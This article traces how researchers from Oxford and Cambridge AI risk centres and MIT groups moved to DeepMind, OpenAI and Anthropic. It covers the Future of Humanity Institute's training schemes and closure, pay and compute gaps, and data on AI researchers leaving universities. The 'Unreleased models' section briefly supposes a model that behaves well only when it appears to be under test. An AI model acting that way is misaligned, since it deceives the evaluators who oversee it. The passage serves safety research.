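# Researchers moving from academic AI risk centres to frontier AI labs

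## The university centres, the companies and what counts as a move

An academic AI risk centre is a university institute or group whose stated work includes catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. Three institutes at Oxford and Cambridge did much to start the field, and two smaller groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now train students in it. Some people from these centres later took jobs at the frontier labs DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are companies that build the most capable AI models.

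The centres may have been research institutions that lost some staff to employers that paid more, or training pipelines, whose main effect was to prepare people for jobs at the labs. Which description fits better depends heavily on who counts as having belonged to a centre and what counts as leaving it for a lab.

### The Oxford and Cambridge centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology writer James Martin, and it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), a former FHI researcher, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned towards AI around the time of a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. FHI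 hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator at FHI. According to its *About us* page, CSER had no postdoctoral researchers until September 2015, and its full-time team of fourteen covers biological risks, environmental risks, AI and extreme technological risk in general, so fewer than fourteen people worked on AI.

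CSER in turn launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 on a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes a network more than a single institute. It was based at Cambridge, with partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, and most of its ten projects employed one or more postdoctoral researchers. One project area was aligning AI with human values; others dealt with democracy or the stories people tell about AI. CFI's later *About the project* page lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partners outside Cambridge. CFI counts as an AI risk centre because its remit includes long-term risk, but a CFI post could be at another university and on a subject that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

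### MIT and the Future of Life Institute

MIT had two research groups, each led by a professor, instead of an institute of this kind. Max Tegmark, a physicist who arrived there in 2004, leads the Tegmark AI Safety Group. On its website, the group invites collaborators who worry about humanity losing control of AI, and it lists six members: Tegmark, four doctoral students and one master's student. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the other, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Neither group gives a founding date, which is common for professors' groups because they form as students join.

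The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit outside the university. People confuse it with Tegmark's group because Tegmark is its president and, according to its *Our history* page, its launch event was held at MIT in May 2014. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists five founders: Tegmark, Tallinn, Victoria Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers under Krakovna ran FLI at first. It now has more than twenty full-time staff, and its *About us* page lists most of them under policy, outreach and grantmaking. FLI also funded university work, including $1.8 million to FHI researchers in its first round of grants in 2015. But someone who goes from FLI to a lab, as Krakovna did when she joined DeepMind, has not moved from an MIT group.

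### The three labs and the work that people took to them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in San Francisco in December 2015. Former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021.

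These dates limit what any count of moves can show, because differences between centres partly reflect which labs existed when their researchers left. For FHI's first five years there was no frontier lab to move to, so a philosopher who left in 2009 for a lectureship was not choosing academia over a lab. For the next five years there was only DeepMind. CSER's first postdocs arrived three months before OpenAI was founded, and a student who left Tegmark's group in 2024 could apply to all three companies.

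The work in these careers includes alignment research and AI governance research. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend; Hadfield-Menell's definition adds the goals and values of society as a whole. One alignment problem is how to build a system that does not learn to resist when people interrupt it. AI governance research studies the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. One example is FHI's proposed "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private firms.

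Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs are good, but nobody knows quite how the resulting model works. Mechanistic interpretability, the speciality of Tegmark's group, tries to work out from those numbers what procedure the model has learned. The group has three increasingly ambitious aims: to diagnose, improve and guarantee a system's trustworthiness. Tegmark insists on the third and says he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial. Much interpretability is also alignment research, so one researcher can fit both labels.

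A former centre researcher at a lab might not do any of this work. The labs also hire people to make models more capable, write software and run offices, so a count of researchers who moved does not alone show what work moved with them.

### Who belonged to a centre

Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors who came and went. The other centres had similar fringes. The ties differ a good deal in strength:

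| Tie | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Staff | A salaried post in research or operations; at FHI usually a contract of two or three years |
| Funded doctoral student | Money from the centre, a degree from a university department; FHI's scheme, begun in 2018, included students of law, engineering and zoology |
| Fellow | Anything from a summer project to a post of two years or more |
| Intern | A short spell of supervised work |
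| Visitor | A desk and a place in the seminars, with an employer elsewhere |
| Affiliate | Anything from regular collaboration to a name on a web page |

A staff post, a doctorate or a long fellowship is enough to say that a centre trained someone. A three-month internship may have changed a person's plans, but it is weaker evidence of training than three years of employment. Affiliates are the hardest to classify because their involvement varied so much. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was an FHI research associate for many years and did substantial work with its members, while other affiliates of these centres contributed little more than their names.

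Another reason to treat students separately is that doctoral students have to leave at the end of their degrees. A high share of students going to companies is therefore weaker evidence of a group's ability to keep people than the same share among its staff. Tegmark's group consists almost entirely of students, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for FHI's salaried researchers.

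### Direct moves, indirect moves and joint appointments

A move is direct if the lab is the person's next main employer after the centre, and indirect if they hold one or more other posts in between. For example, a hypothetical researcher who left FHI in 2018, spent two years at a non-profit and joined DeepMind in 2020 would have made an indirect move, and the non-profit may also have helped prepare her for the job. The longer the gap, the weaker the case that working at the centre led to the job at the lab.

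A person with a joint appointment holds both a university post and a lab post. They still work for the university, but may spend much of their working week on the lab's work.

Some links between centres and labs do not count as moves. Armstrong wrote a 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind but stayed at FHI. Sitting on a lab's board or advising it from outside does not count either, because neither is employment. A person who works at OpenAI and then at Anthropic counts once.

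### The lab share and its bounds

The lab share of a group is a simple fraction:

lab share = people who later worked at one of the three labs ÷ all people in the group

Some people cannot be traced, so the share who moved to a lab is uncertain. In an invented example, a centre had 40 staff over its lifetime. Ten later worked at a lab, twenty went elsewhere, and nobody can trace the other ten. If none of the untraced ten joined a lab, the share is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. If all of them did, it is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. The true share lies between these bounds, and the gap between them equals the untraced fraction of the group.

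Leaving out the untraced people gives 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent, which probably overstates the share who joined labs. The figure is right only if the untraced joined labs as often as the traced did, which is doubtful. Lab researchers sign papers and appear in company announcements, but someone who went into the civil service or became a schoolteacher may leave no public trail.

The choice of group matters as much. Including twenty more affiliates of the same centre, all of them professors who stayed in their university posts, would lower the bounds to 17 and 33 per cent, even though no one's career would be any different.

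For the pipeline question, the bounds are more useful than any single estimate. If the lower bound is above one half, most of the group went to labs, wherever the untraced people went. If the upper bound is below one half, most did not. If one half falls between the bounds, the data can't settle the question. Even a decisive result applies only to the people on the list, because the formula doesn't account for anyone missing from it.

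### What the records can support

None of these centres appears to have published an official census of its alumni and their later employers. The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists four kinds of place that now work on its topics (AI labs, government agencies, non-profits and academic centres) but gives no numbers for any of them. Sandberg's history is the fullest account of FHI, but he warns in its preamble that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

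The nearest thing to a census is AI Watch, a volunteer database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice maintains. It lists 71 people under FHI, 47 under CFI and 25 under CSER. Seven of the FHI people, or about 10 per cent, also appear in its lists for the three labs. That figure is a very poor estimate of the share who went to work at the labs. Two of the seven are Bostrom, who was an outside adviser to DeepMind, and Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board. Dafoe, who did go to DeepMind, is missing because AI Watch lists no post for him there.

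The Cambridge lists are even looser. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both appear under CSER, and Hassabis appears under CFI. Four of the 25 people listed under CSER are also listed at a lab, but one is Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and did not train at a Cambridge centre. Matching by name can also miss moves. AI Watch lists Beth Barnes at CSER and Elizabeth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, but they are the same person.

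The lists are also incomplete. The FHI entry omits Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's two-year scheme for young researchers, and Robert Long, who led its programme on digital minds. FHI had 40 staff at its peak, short contracts and a steady turnover of interns over nineteen years, so well over 71 people must have passed through it.

AI Watch also has no end date for 6,172 of its 9,061 positions. Some of those jobs are current, but the missing dates often make it impossible to tell whether a person joined a lab before or after working at a centre, or whether they moved directly. The database was last updated in June 2024, two months after FHI closed, so it omits later moves. It is still good for finding names to check individually against better evidence.

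MIT's library publishes theses with the adviser's name, which provides a more systematic starting point. Kantamneni's *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* and Lad's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024) both list Tegmark as adviser. Kantamneni is on the group's list of members and Lad is not, which illustrates how quickly a page of current members loses people. Searching the library by adviser should find most of those who finished a degree, but it will miss postdocs, visitors and students who left early, and it won't show where anyone went next.

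## How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute trained researchers and why they left

For its first thirteen years FHI trained people mainly by employing them. A junior researcher applied for an ordinary university post and went before an appointment panel that included philosophers from outside the institute. David Wallace, who sat on a couple of the early panels, recalls in a comment under Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* that the remit was broad and that the people FHI hired shaped it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Anders Sandberg, interviewing for one of the three research posts under Nick Bostrom, explained some neuroscience to the faculty's assessors and told them he could design websites.

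Those first researchers had limited freedom to choose their topics. Money was short, so they took on work that funders wanted and wrote papers that other academics would recognise. But FHI could offer them time, since its staff had no teaching duties and the pressure to publish in journals eased over the years.

By 2018 FHI had money but too few of the recruits it wanted. Its job advertisements drew plenty of applicants, but Sandberg writes that they often knew one narrow topic and had little interest in linking it to anyone else's. FHI started the Research Scholars Programme and a set of doctoral scholarships that year to fill the gap. A reader's comment under *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a 2018 notice on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the problem from the applicant's side. Someone who wanted to stay in academia, but had not yet built up expertise on the problems that seemed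 most important, would probably end up working on whatever the available PhD supervisors favoured.

### The Research Scholars Programme

Research scholars held two-year salaried jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around six posts at the launch and took nine people, who started in October 2018. The programme's manager, rosehadshar (2020), reports in *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like* that about 150 people applied for those nine places and about 250 for the ten in the next round. Roughly 6 per cent and then 4 per cent of applicants took up places, although a few people turned down offers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who directed the programme, estimated from memory that just under half of the successful applicants were previously unknown to everyone on the selection committee. He had at least spoken to the others, in many cases only once.

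The common subject was macrostrategy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s name for working out which actions today matter most for the long-term future. On its *Research Scholars Programme* page, FHI invited both people still finishing a first degree and people with doctorates, and asked for little research experience. It advised anyone who already had a clear long-term topic to do a PhD instead.

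Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Up to four times a year they could spend six weeks on a small project under a supervisor, and in the second year they did a larger one that took three to six months. They met a personal adviser every fortnight and had a quarterly review with a board they had chosen. FHI paid for research trips and was happy for scholars to leave early if something better came up.

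About 11 of the 19 scholars answered the manager's questions about the experience. Most praised the freedom, and several struggled with it. One had trained in mathematics, where it was at least possible to tell whether a proof was valid, but at FHI could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace. A philosopher missed having senior people who knew the subject. The programme seems to have been good practice in choosing problems but weaker training in the methods of any one discipline.

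The work FHI highlighted was correspondingly varied. It included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 alignment preprint, a study in *Science* of measures against COVID-19, and advice to the Mexican government on its AI strategy. Scholars also ran summer schools and supervised people even more junior than themselves.

### Doctoral scholarships and summer fellowships

The doctoral scholarships suited students who had already settled on a topic. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* page, students first had to apply to an ordinary doctoral programme at Oxford and could then apply to FHI for one of a small number of scholarships. FHI also encouraged these students to take part in its research, which gave a zoologist or a lawyer interested in catastrophic risk colleagues who shared that interest.

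The summer fellowship was the shortest way into FHI. It grew out of a similar scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. That scheme took 11 fellows from about 90 applicants in 2019. The following year, FHI took 27 from about 300 and ran the six-week fellowship online because of the pandemic. The organisers' *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes the programme in unusual detail.

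Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance and only three on technical AI safety. The other eleven chose biosecurity, macrostrategy or policy. All but three had a mentor, whom they met about once a week. Most of the organisations that supplied mentors were non-profits or university institutes, but one was OpenAI.

The organisers wanted to change fellows' career plans, introduce them to people and improve their skills. They thought six weeks was a little short for a research project and did not expect most of the benefit to come from finished papers. The fellows' ratings support this emphasis. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), they gave mentoring 1.73 and introductions to FHI researchers 1.67, but their final presentations only 1.00. In two cases the fellow and mentor went on to do paid work together. The ratings are opinions from the end of a short course, so they cannot show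 whether anyone's career changed in the long run.

### Contracts and the odds of staying

Researchers who joined FHI through these schemes or in ordinary research posts were unlikely to have a permanent career there. Sandberg says FHI used short contracts because dismissing anyone at the university was nearly impossible, so it could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the job ended automatically. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

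For a cohort of ten, the arithmetic is short:

10 × 0.3 = 3 offers of an extension

The other seven had to leave after two or three years, and some of the three may have turned the offer down. If FHI had renewed second contracts at the same rate, about one of the ten would have remained after four to six years. Sandberg gives no figure for second renewals, and his 30 per cent is a recollection. But even if the rate was 40 per cent, six of the ten would have had to leave after their first contract, and at 20 per cent, eight would have.

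At the same rate, if all of the roughly 40 staff at FHI's peak had been on three-year contracts, about nine would have left each year (40 × 0.7 ÷ 3). With two-year contracts, fourteen would have left. Both numbers are probably too high, because Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord each stayed for well over a decade. Even so, FHI needed to recruit steadily to stay the same size.

Sandberg counts the short contracts as a strength, partly because they attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. Richard Chappell objected in a comment on the report's EA Forum post. He accepted short contracts for untested juniors, but pointed out that an academic with tenure and a family would be unlikely to give up a permanent job for one. Another commenter worried about the effect on people's mental health. FHI's terms therefore favoured young, mobile researchers, most of whom needed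 a new job within three years, whether or not a frontier lab was hiring.

The first scholars to finish show where such people went. Ten left the programme in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* names the plans of eight:

| Next step | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Another post at FHI | 3 |
| Further study | 2 |
| Postdoctoral fellowship elsewhere at Oxford | 1 |
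| Research analyst at an emerging-technology research centre | 1 |
| Running a new research institute on a $200,000 grant | 1 |
| Not public | 2 |

None of the eight people with known plans went straight to a frontier lab. One of the two students had a doctoral place funded by DeepMind and a British research council, but this was a scholarship, not a job at DeepMind. The two people with undisclosed plans could both have taken lab jobs, so between 0 and 20 per cent of the group moved directly to a lab. The group is tiny, and some of its members may have joined labs later.

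### The freeze, the spin-out and the closure

FHI should have been able to keep more of these people. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was by then its most important funder. The donation behind the grant was then the largest in the Philosophy Faculty's history, but much of the money remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments, which slowed recruitment at first, and then the hiring freezes.

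In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised about eight more posts for scholars, with interviews due in early October and a start date the following spring. Late that year the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Although it sometimes agreed to exceptions, the usual ways of joining FHI began to close. FHI announced on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that it would not take applications in 2021.

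Sandberg writes that the institute's AI governance team became independent as GovAI in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. The institute lost a good part of its staff at once, though none of them had to join a company to leave. Any of them who later went from GovAI to a lab moved there from the institute indirectly.

The rest of the senior staff also discussed whether to leave the university, move to one of its colleges or transfer to the physics faculty. None of these plans went ahead. Ough reports that staff valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up.

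Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put too little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had hurt FHI. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

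By June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

A separate scandal followed in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist, and he went back to work. Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

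The email probably did not cause the closure, although it cannot have helped FHI's standing. The freeze came more than two years before the scandal. Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in its decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Someone the university had consulted in an earlier review of FHI's position also commented under *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal.

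### Who was at fault

FHI's staff mostly blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Their favourite example is a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had first volunteered at FHI for basic office work, needed 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. In a more serious case, Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about second waves. A donor offered to pay, but part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The university's rules made the donation too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened.

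Every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the faculty had designed the freezes to throttle FHI. Bostrom describes a clash of cultures in which the faculty was used to replacing a teacher of ancient philosophy once every forty years, while he wanted to hire quickly, from any discipline, and change direction when the research did.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years before he left for CSER, gives a different account. He wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and in the comments under Sandberg's report he named Bostrom's handling of the faculty as probably the biggest single cause of the outcome. Many of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting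 the bill. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and this was badly received.

Sandberg concedes much of this, admitting that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of Oxford, and somewhat failed to reorganise itself as it grew. Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint in his letter while the institute was still open. These admissions are more credible because they come from people who wanted FHI to survive. Ó hÉigeartaigh left long before the freeze, so he knows at first hand how the relationship began to go wrong but not why the faculty acted in 2020.

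The faculty's reasons are much harder to establish. Chris Timpson, its chair from 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and Oxford issued only a general statement about reviewing the best structures for its research. The claim that the freeze was deliberately hostile therefore rests on the beliefs of the people it affected.

The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with big questions and ties to effective altruism, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough calls it less zany and more academically legible. An institute of this kind could evidently work within the faculty's rules if it produced work that philosophers recognised, which counts against the idea that Oxford would have closed FHI whatever FHI did. That doesn't excuse the 308 emails. Most plausibly, FHI neglected a relationship it depended on, and the faculty then responded far more harshly than unpaid phone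 bills could justify.

### How many departures the freeze can explain

Sandberg writes that the freeze led to the loss of lead researchers and especially of FHI's promising junior cohort. His own renewal rate suggests that the freeze explains fewer of the junior departures than this implies. At that rate, if FHI had hired ten people on two-year contracts in 2019, about seven would have left in 2021 even without the freeze. If the freeze had stopped every extension, which Sandberg does not claim, it would account for only the other three departures. Some people may also have left before their contracts ended because the institute was shrinking, but neither Sandberg nor Ough gives a number.

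The freeze also cannot explain departures before late 2020. Jan Leike had gone to DeepMind by 2017 and Miles Brundage to OpenAI by 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left years earlier, partly because he disliked a culture that praised administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. Most of the ten scholars who finished in autumn 2020 had arranged their next steps by that summer.

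The shrinking headcount is also weak evidence of an exodus. People left FHI every year as their contracts ended, so once it stopped replacing them it would have shrunk even if nobody left early. Another large group left with GovAI. If Sandberg is right about the motive, the faculty's restrictions caused that departure, but most of the team's work continued under a new employer.

The freeze made it harder to stay in the field at Oxford. Three of the ten scholars who left in 2020 had moved into other FHI jobs, but a scholar who finished in 2022 would have needed an exception from the faculty to do the same. The freeze also reduced the number of people FHI could train, since it could not take on the next eight scholars or 27 summer fellows.

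The cause is straightforward only for the staff who remained at the end, who left because the faculty refused to renew their contracts. As FHI declined, some of its best-known researchers went somewhere other than the labs. Ough describes what four long-serving researchers did next. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that works on safe AI, Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy, Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

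## What drew AI researchers from universities to companies

Many researchers had to leave FHI because of short contracts and a hiring freeze, and some of them then chose companies. Companies paid more, owned far more computing power and had models that nobody outside could use yet, all of which appealed to almost anyone who worked on AI. Safety researchers had a further reason to join if they believed their work would have most effect at the companies building the models.

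### Pay

The best earnings data come from the United States. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to Census Bureau records of their jobs and wages from 2001 to 2021. The gap at the top grew fivefold:

| Annual earnings, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
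| Top 1 per cent in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

Few junior researchers could expect anything like $1.94 million, but researchers who left for industry saw their earnings rise by 63 per cent relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. On average, someone who would have earned $90,000 after moving to another university would have earned about $147,000 at a company.

The frontier labs may well pay more than that, because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer other than a university or college as industry, including hospitals and non-profits, and their data stop before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The data also cover all AI research, so the premium for safety work could be larger or smaller.

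Press reports tend to focus on extreme pay offers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay first published in *Nature*, mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. That researcher had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is a poor guide to what someone with a new doctorate in alignment would get.

The pay gap is also older than the current boom. By 2017, British universities were losing AI researchers to technology firms that paid two to five times their university salaries. FHI was hiring in that market and could rarely offer permanent jobs to make up for the lower pay.

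Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. The average industry salary is 1.63 times the university one, so it would still be about 30 per cent higher after a 20 per cent cut. A company that lets its researchers publish can therefore offer one of the main attractions of a university and still pay more.

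### Computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few universities can afford them. In the early 2010s academic labs built about 65 per cent of large machine-learning models on their own, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). In the 2020s their share fell below 10 per cent. By 2025 companies were producing more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the Korean journalist 이 in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*.

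Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said she joined DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿. Her Berkeley colleague Joey Gonzalez told The Information, a technology news site, that once he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to a university and work with poorly equipped graduate students. The Chinese journalist 张 summarises his comments in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

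The need for computing power is a good explanation for why experimental alignment researchers left the centres for companies, but a weak one for why governance researchers did. Testing how a large model behaves under different kinds of training takes many chips, while a philosopher or lawyer working on AI governance needs hardly any.

Joint appointments have let researchers work for a company while keeping a university post. In 2014 DeepMind hired all seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory. Three were professors who kept their university posts, and DeepMind gave Oxford millions in research funding. Bari, a New York University academic quoted in Fortune (2025), thinks such arrangements have declined because competition for talent is so intense. Other professors told the magazine that they had seen no change.

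### Unreleased models

Companies test their new models, and often use them internally, before releasing them to the public. Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that lab staff have models months ahead of the public ones. This early access matters a good deal to safety researchers. If a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test, a researcher inside the company may discover this early enough to change the training. An outside researcher can't start studying the model until its release, and by the time she has a result, the company may already be working on a successor.

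The models also help with research on other subjects. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's report that, for the median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and a day's worth of agent work may not produce an equivalent amount of useful results. Even so, researchers with no particular interest in studying unreleased models might want a job that gave them access to those models.

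### How often AI researchers leave universities

These attractions applied to AI researchers in general, so many people from the centres might have joined companies even if the centres had done nothing to prepare them. Akcigit and colleagues found that 48 per cent of American AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. During the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021.

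An annual rate of 6.6 per cent sounds low, but it adds up over a career:

share gone after ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

If the rate stayed constant and nobody came back, 19 per cent of a group of young researchers would leave over a three-year contract, and about half would leave within a decade.

Akcigit and colleagues would count someone who left a university for an independent research charity as having gone to industry, so these rates don't measure moves to frontier labs. They also found that after 2017 younger researchers moved more often to firms that were more than 20 years old and had over 1,000 employees, while their rate of moves to other employers stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic were both too young to be among those older firms.

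New PhDs go to companies much more often than established academics do. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. The share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after their degree fell from about 61 per cent in 2005 to 47 per cent in 2020. The share working at six large technology firms, which include DeepMind's owner but not OpenAI or Anthropic, rose from 5 to 11 per cent.

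The latest figures suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024. It says that the share going to industry stayed flat and that all the growth went to academia. These two claims cannot both be right, because industry's share must fall if academia takes all the growth.

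The percentages in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the index, clear this up. Industry took 77 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2022 and 62.75 per cent in 2024. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 two years later, which gives:

2022: 100 × 0.77 = 77 people to industry

2024: 122 × 0.6275 ≈ 77 people to industry

The number stayed flat while the share fell. The starting point is less certain, because 爱范儿 cites a lower figure for 2022, 70.7 per cent, from the AI Index. On either figure, companies remain the usual destination for new AI PhDs, and it is not unusual for half the graduates from a group of doctoral students to join them.

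### Are young stars 100 times likelier to leave?

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. It reports that top researchers had moved to industry in significant numbers over the previous decade, particularly to major technology firms, and that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to go.

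OpenAlex takes an author's employer from the affiliation on each paper, not from employment records, so a move shows up only when someone who used to publish from a university publishes from a company. A researcher who joins a lab and never publishes again does not appear to have moved. Akcigit and colleagues built their census dataset partly to avoid this problem.

People often repeat the study's finding that young, highly cited researchers are 100 times likelier to move to industry. According to Sanders and Schneier, the finding compares researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited with people ten years into their careers who had an average number of citations. The ratio therefore reflects differences in both career stage and citations, and does not compare highly cited young researchers with other young researchers or with academics in general.

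The ratio also doesn't measure how many people left. If 10 per cent of the young stars moved in a given year, only 0.1 per cent of the comparison group did. That would be surprisingly low, because someone ten years into a research career is often still under 40, and 6.6 per cent of American AI academics under 40 left in 2021. Publication data miss some movers, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The estimate also comes from a statistical model, and models are usually least reliable when they compare extreme cases. The direction of the finding is believable, but I don't expect the factor of 100 to hold for the staff of a small institute, few of whom can have been among the most cited researchers in AI.

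Miserocchi and colleagues offer firmer evidence that companies look for researchers early in their careers. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Students and postdocs gained the most. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at the large firms and helped women get tenure-track university jobs.

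### What researchers publish after they move

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues measured this by comparing them with researchers who moved between universities, since both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs:

effect of leaving = change among those who went to industry − change among those who moved within academia

Those who left wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 per cent more patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found that publications fell by a similar 57 per cent five years after a move to a large firm, relative to people who took tenure-track posts, and by 46 per cent for AI papers alone.

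The drop in the number of papers researchers publish after moving to companies is much better established than any drop in quality. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that novelty and impact both tended to decline after a move. An earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found signs that movers' academic impact stagnated. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who went to the large firms produced more high-impact AI papers (those in the top tenth by citations) and fewer high-impact papers in the rest of computer science. The studies cover different employers and measure impact differently, so both results could be true.

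Safety researchers who join a company may lose less freedom to publish than colleagues who work on making models more capable. The Italian journalist De Agostini (2026), summarising a report in The Atlantic, writes in *Intelligenza artificiale* that the research companies still publish tends to be about safety more than the abilities of their most advanced models. Citation counts also leave out unpublished work that makes a model safer.

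### Whether safety research does more good inside a lab

The case for joining a lab is that a safety method protects nobody until a company uses it. An employee can try the method on the next model and argue for it with the people who decide how to train that model. Dragan's reason for joining DeepMind supports only part of this case. She wanted resources, which a university with an enormous computing budget could in principle have supplied, but no budget would give an outsider a say in how a company trains its models.

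Staff who study AI's economic effects defend their position in a similar way. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, on leave from Duke University, argues that his team helps policymakers by publishing quickly. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says its research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Both men work for the companies they defend, and the real test is whether a company will publish a result that could cost it a lot of money.

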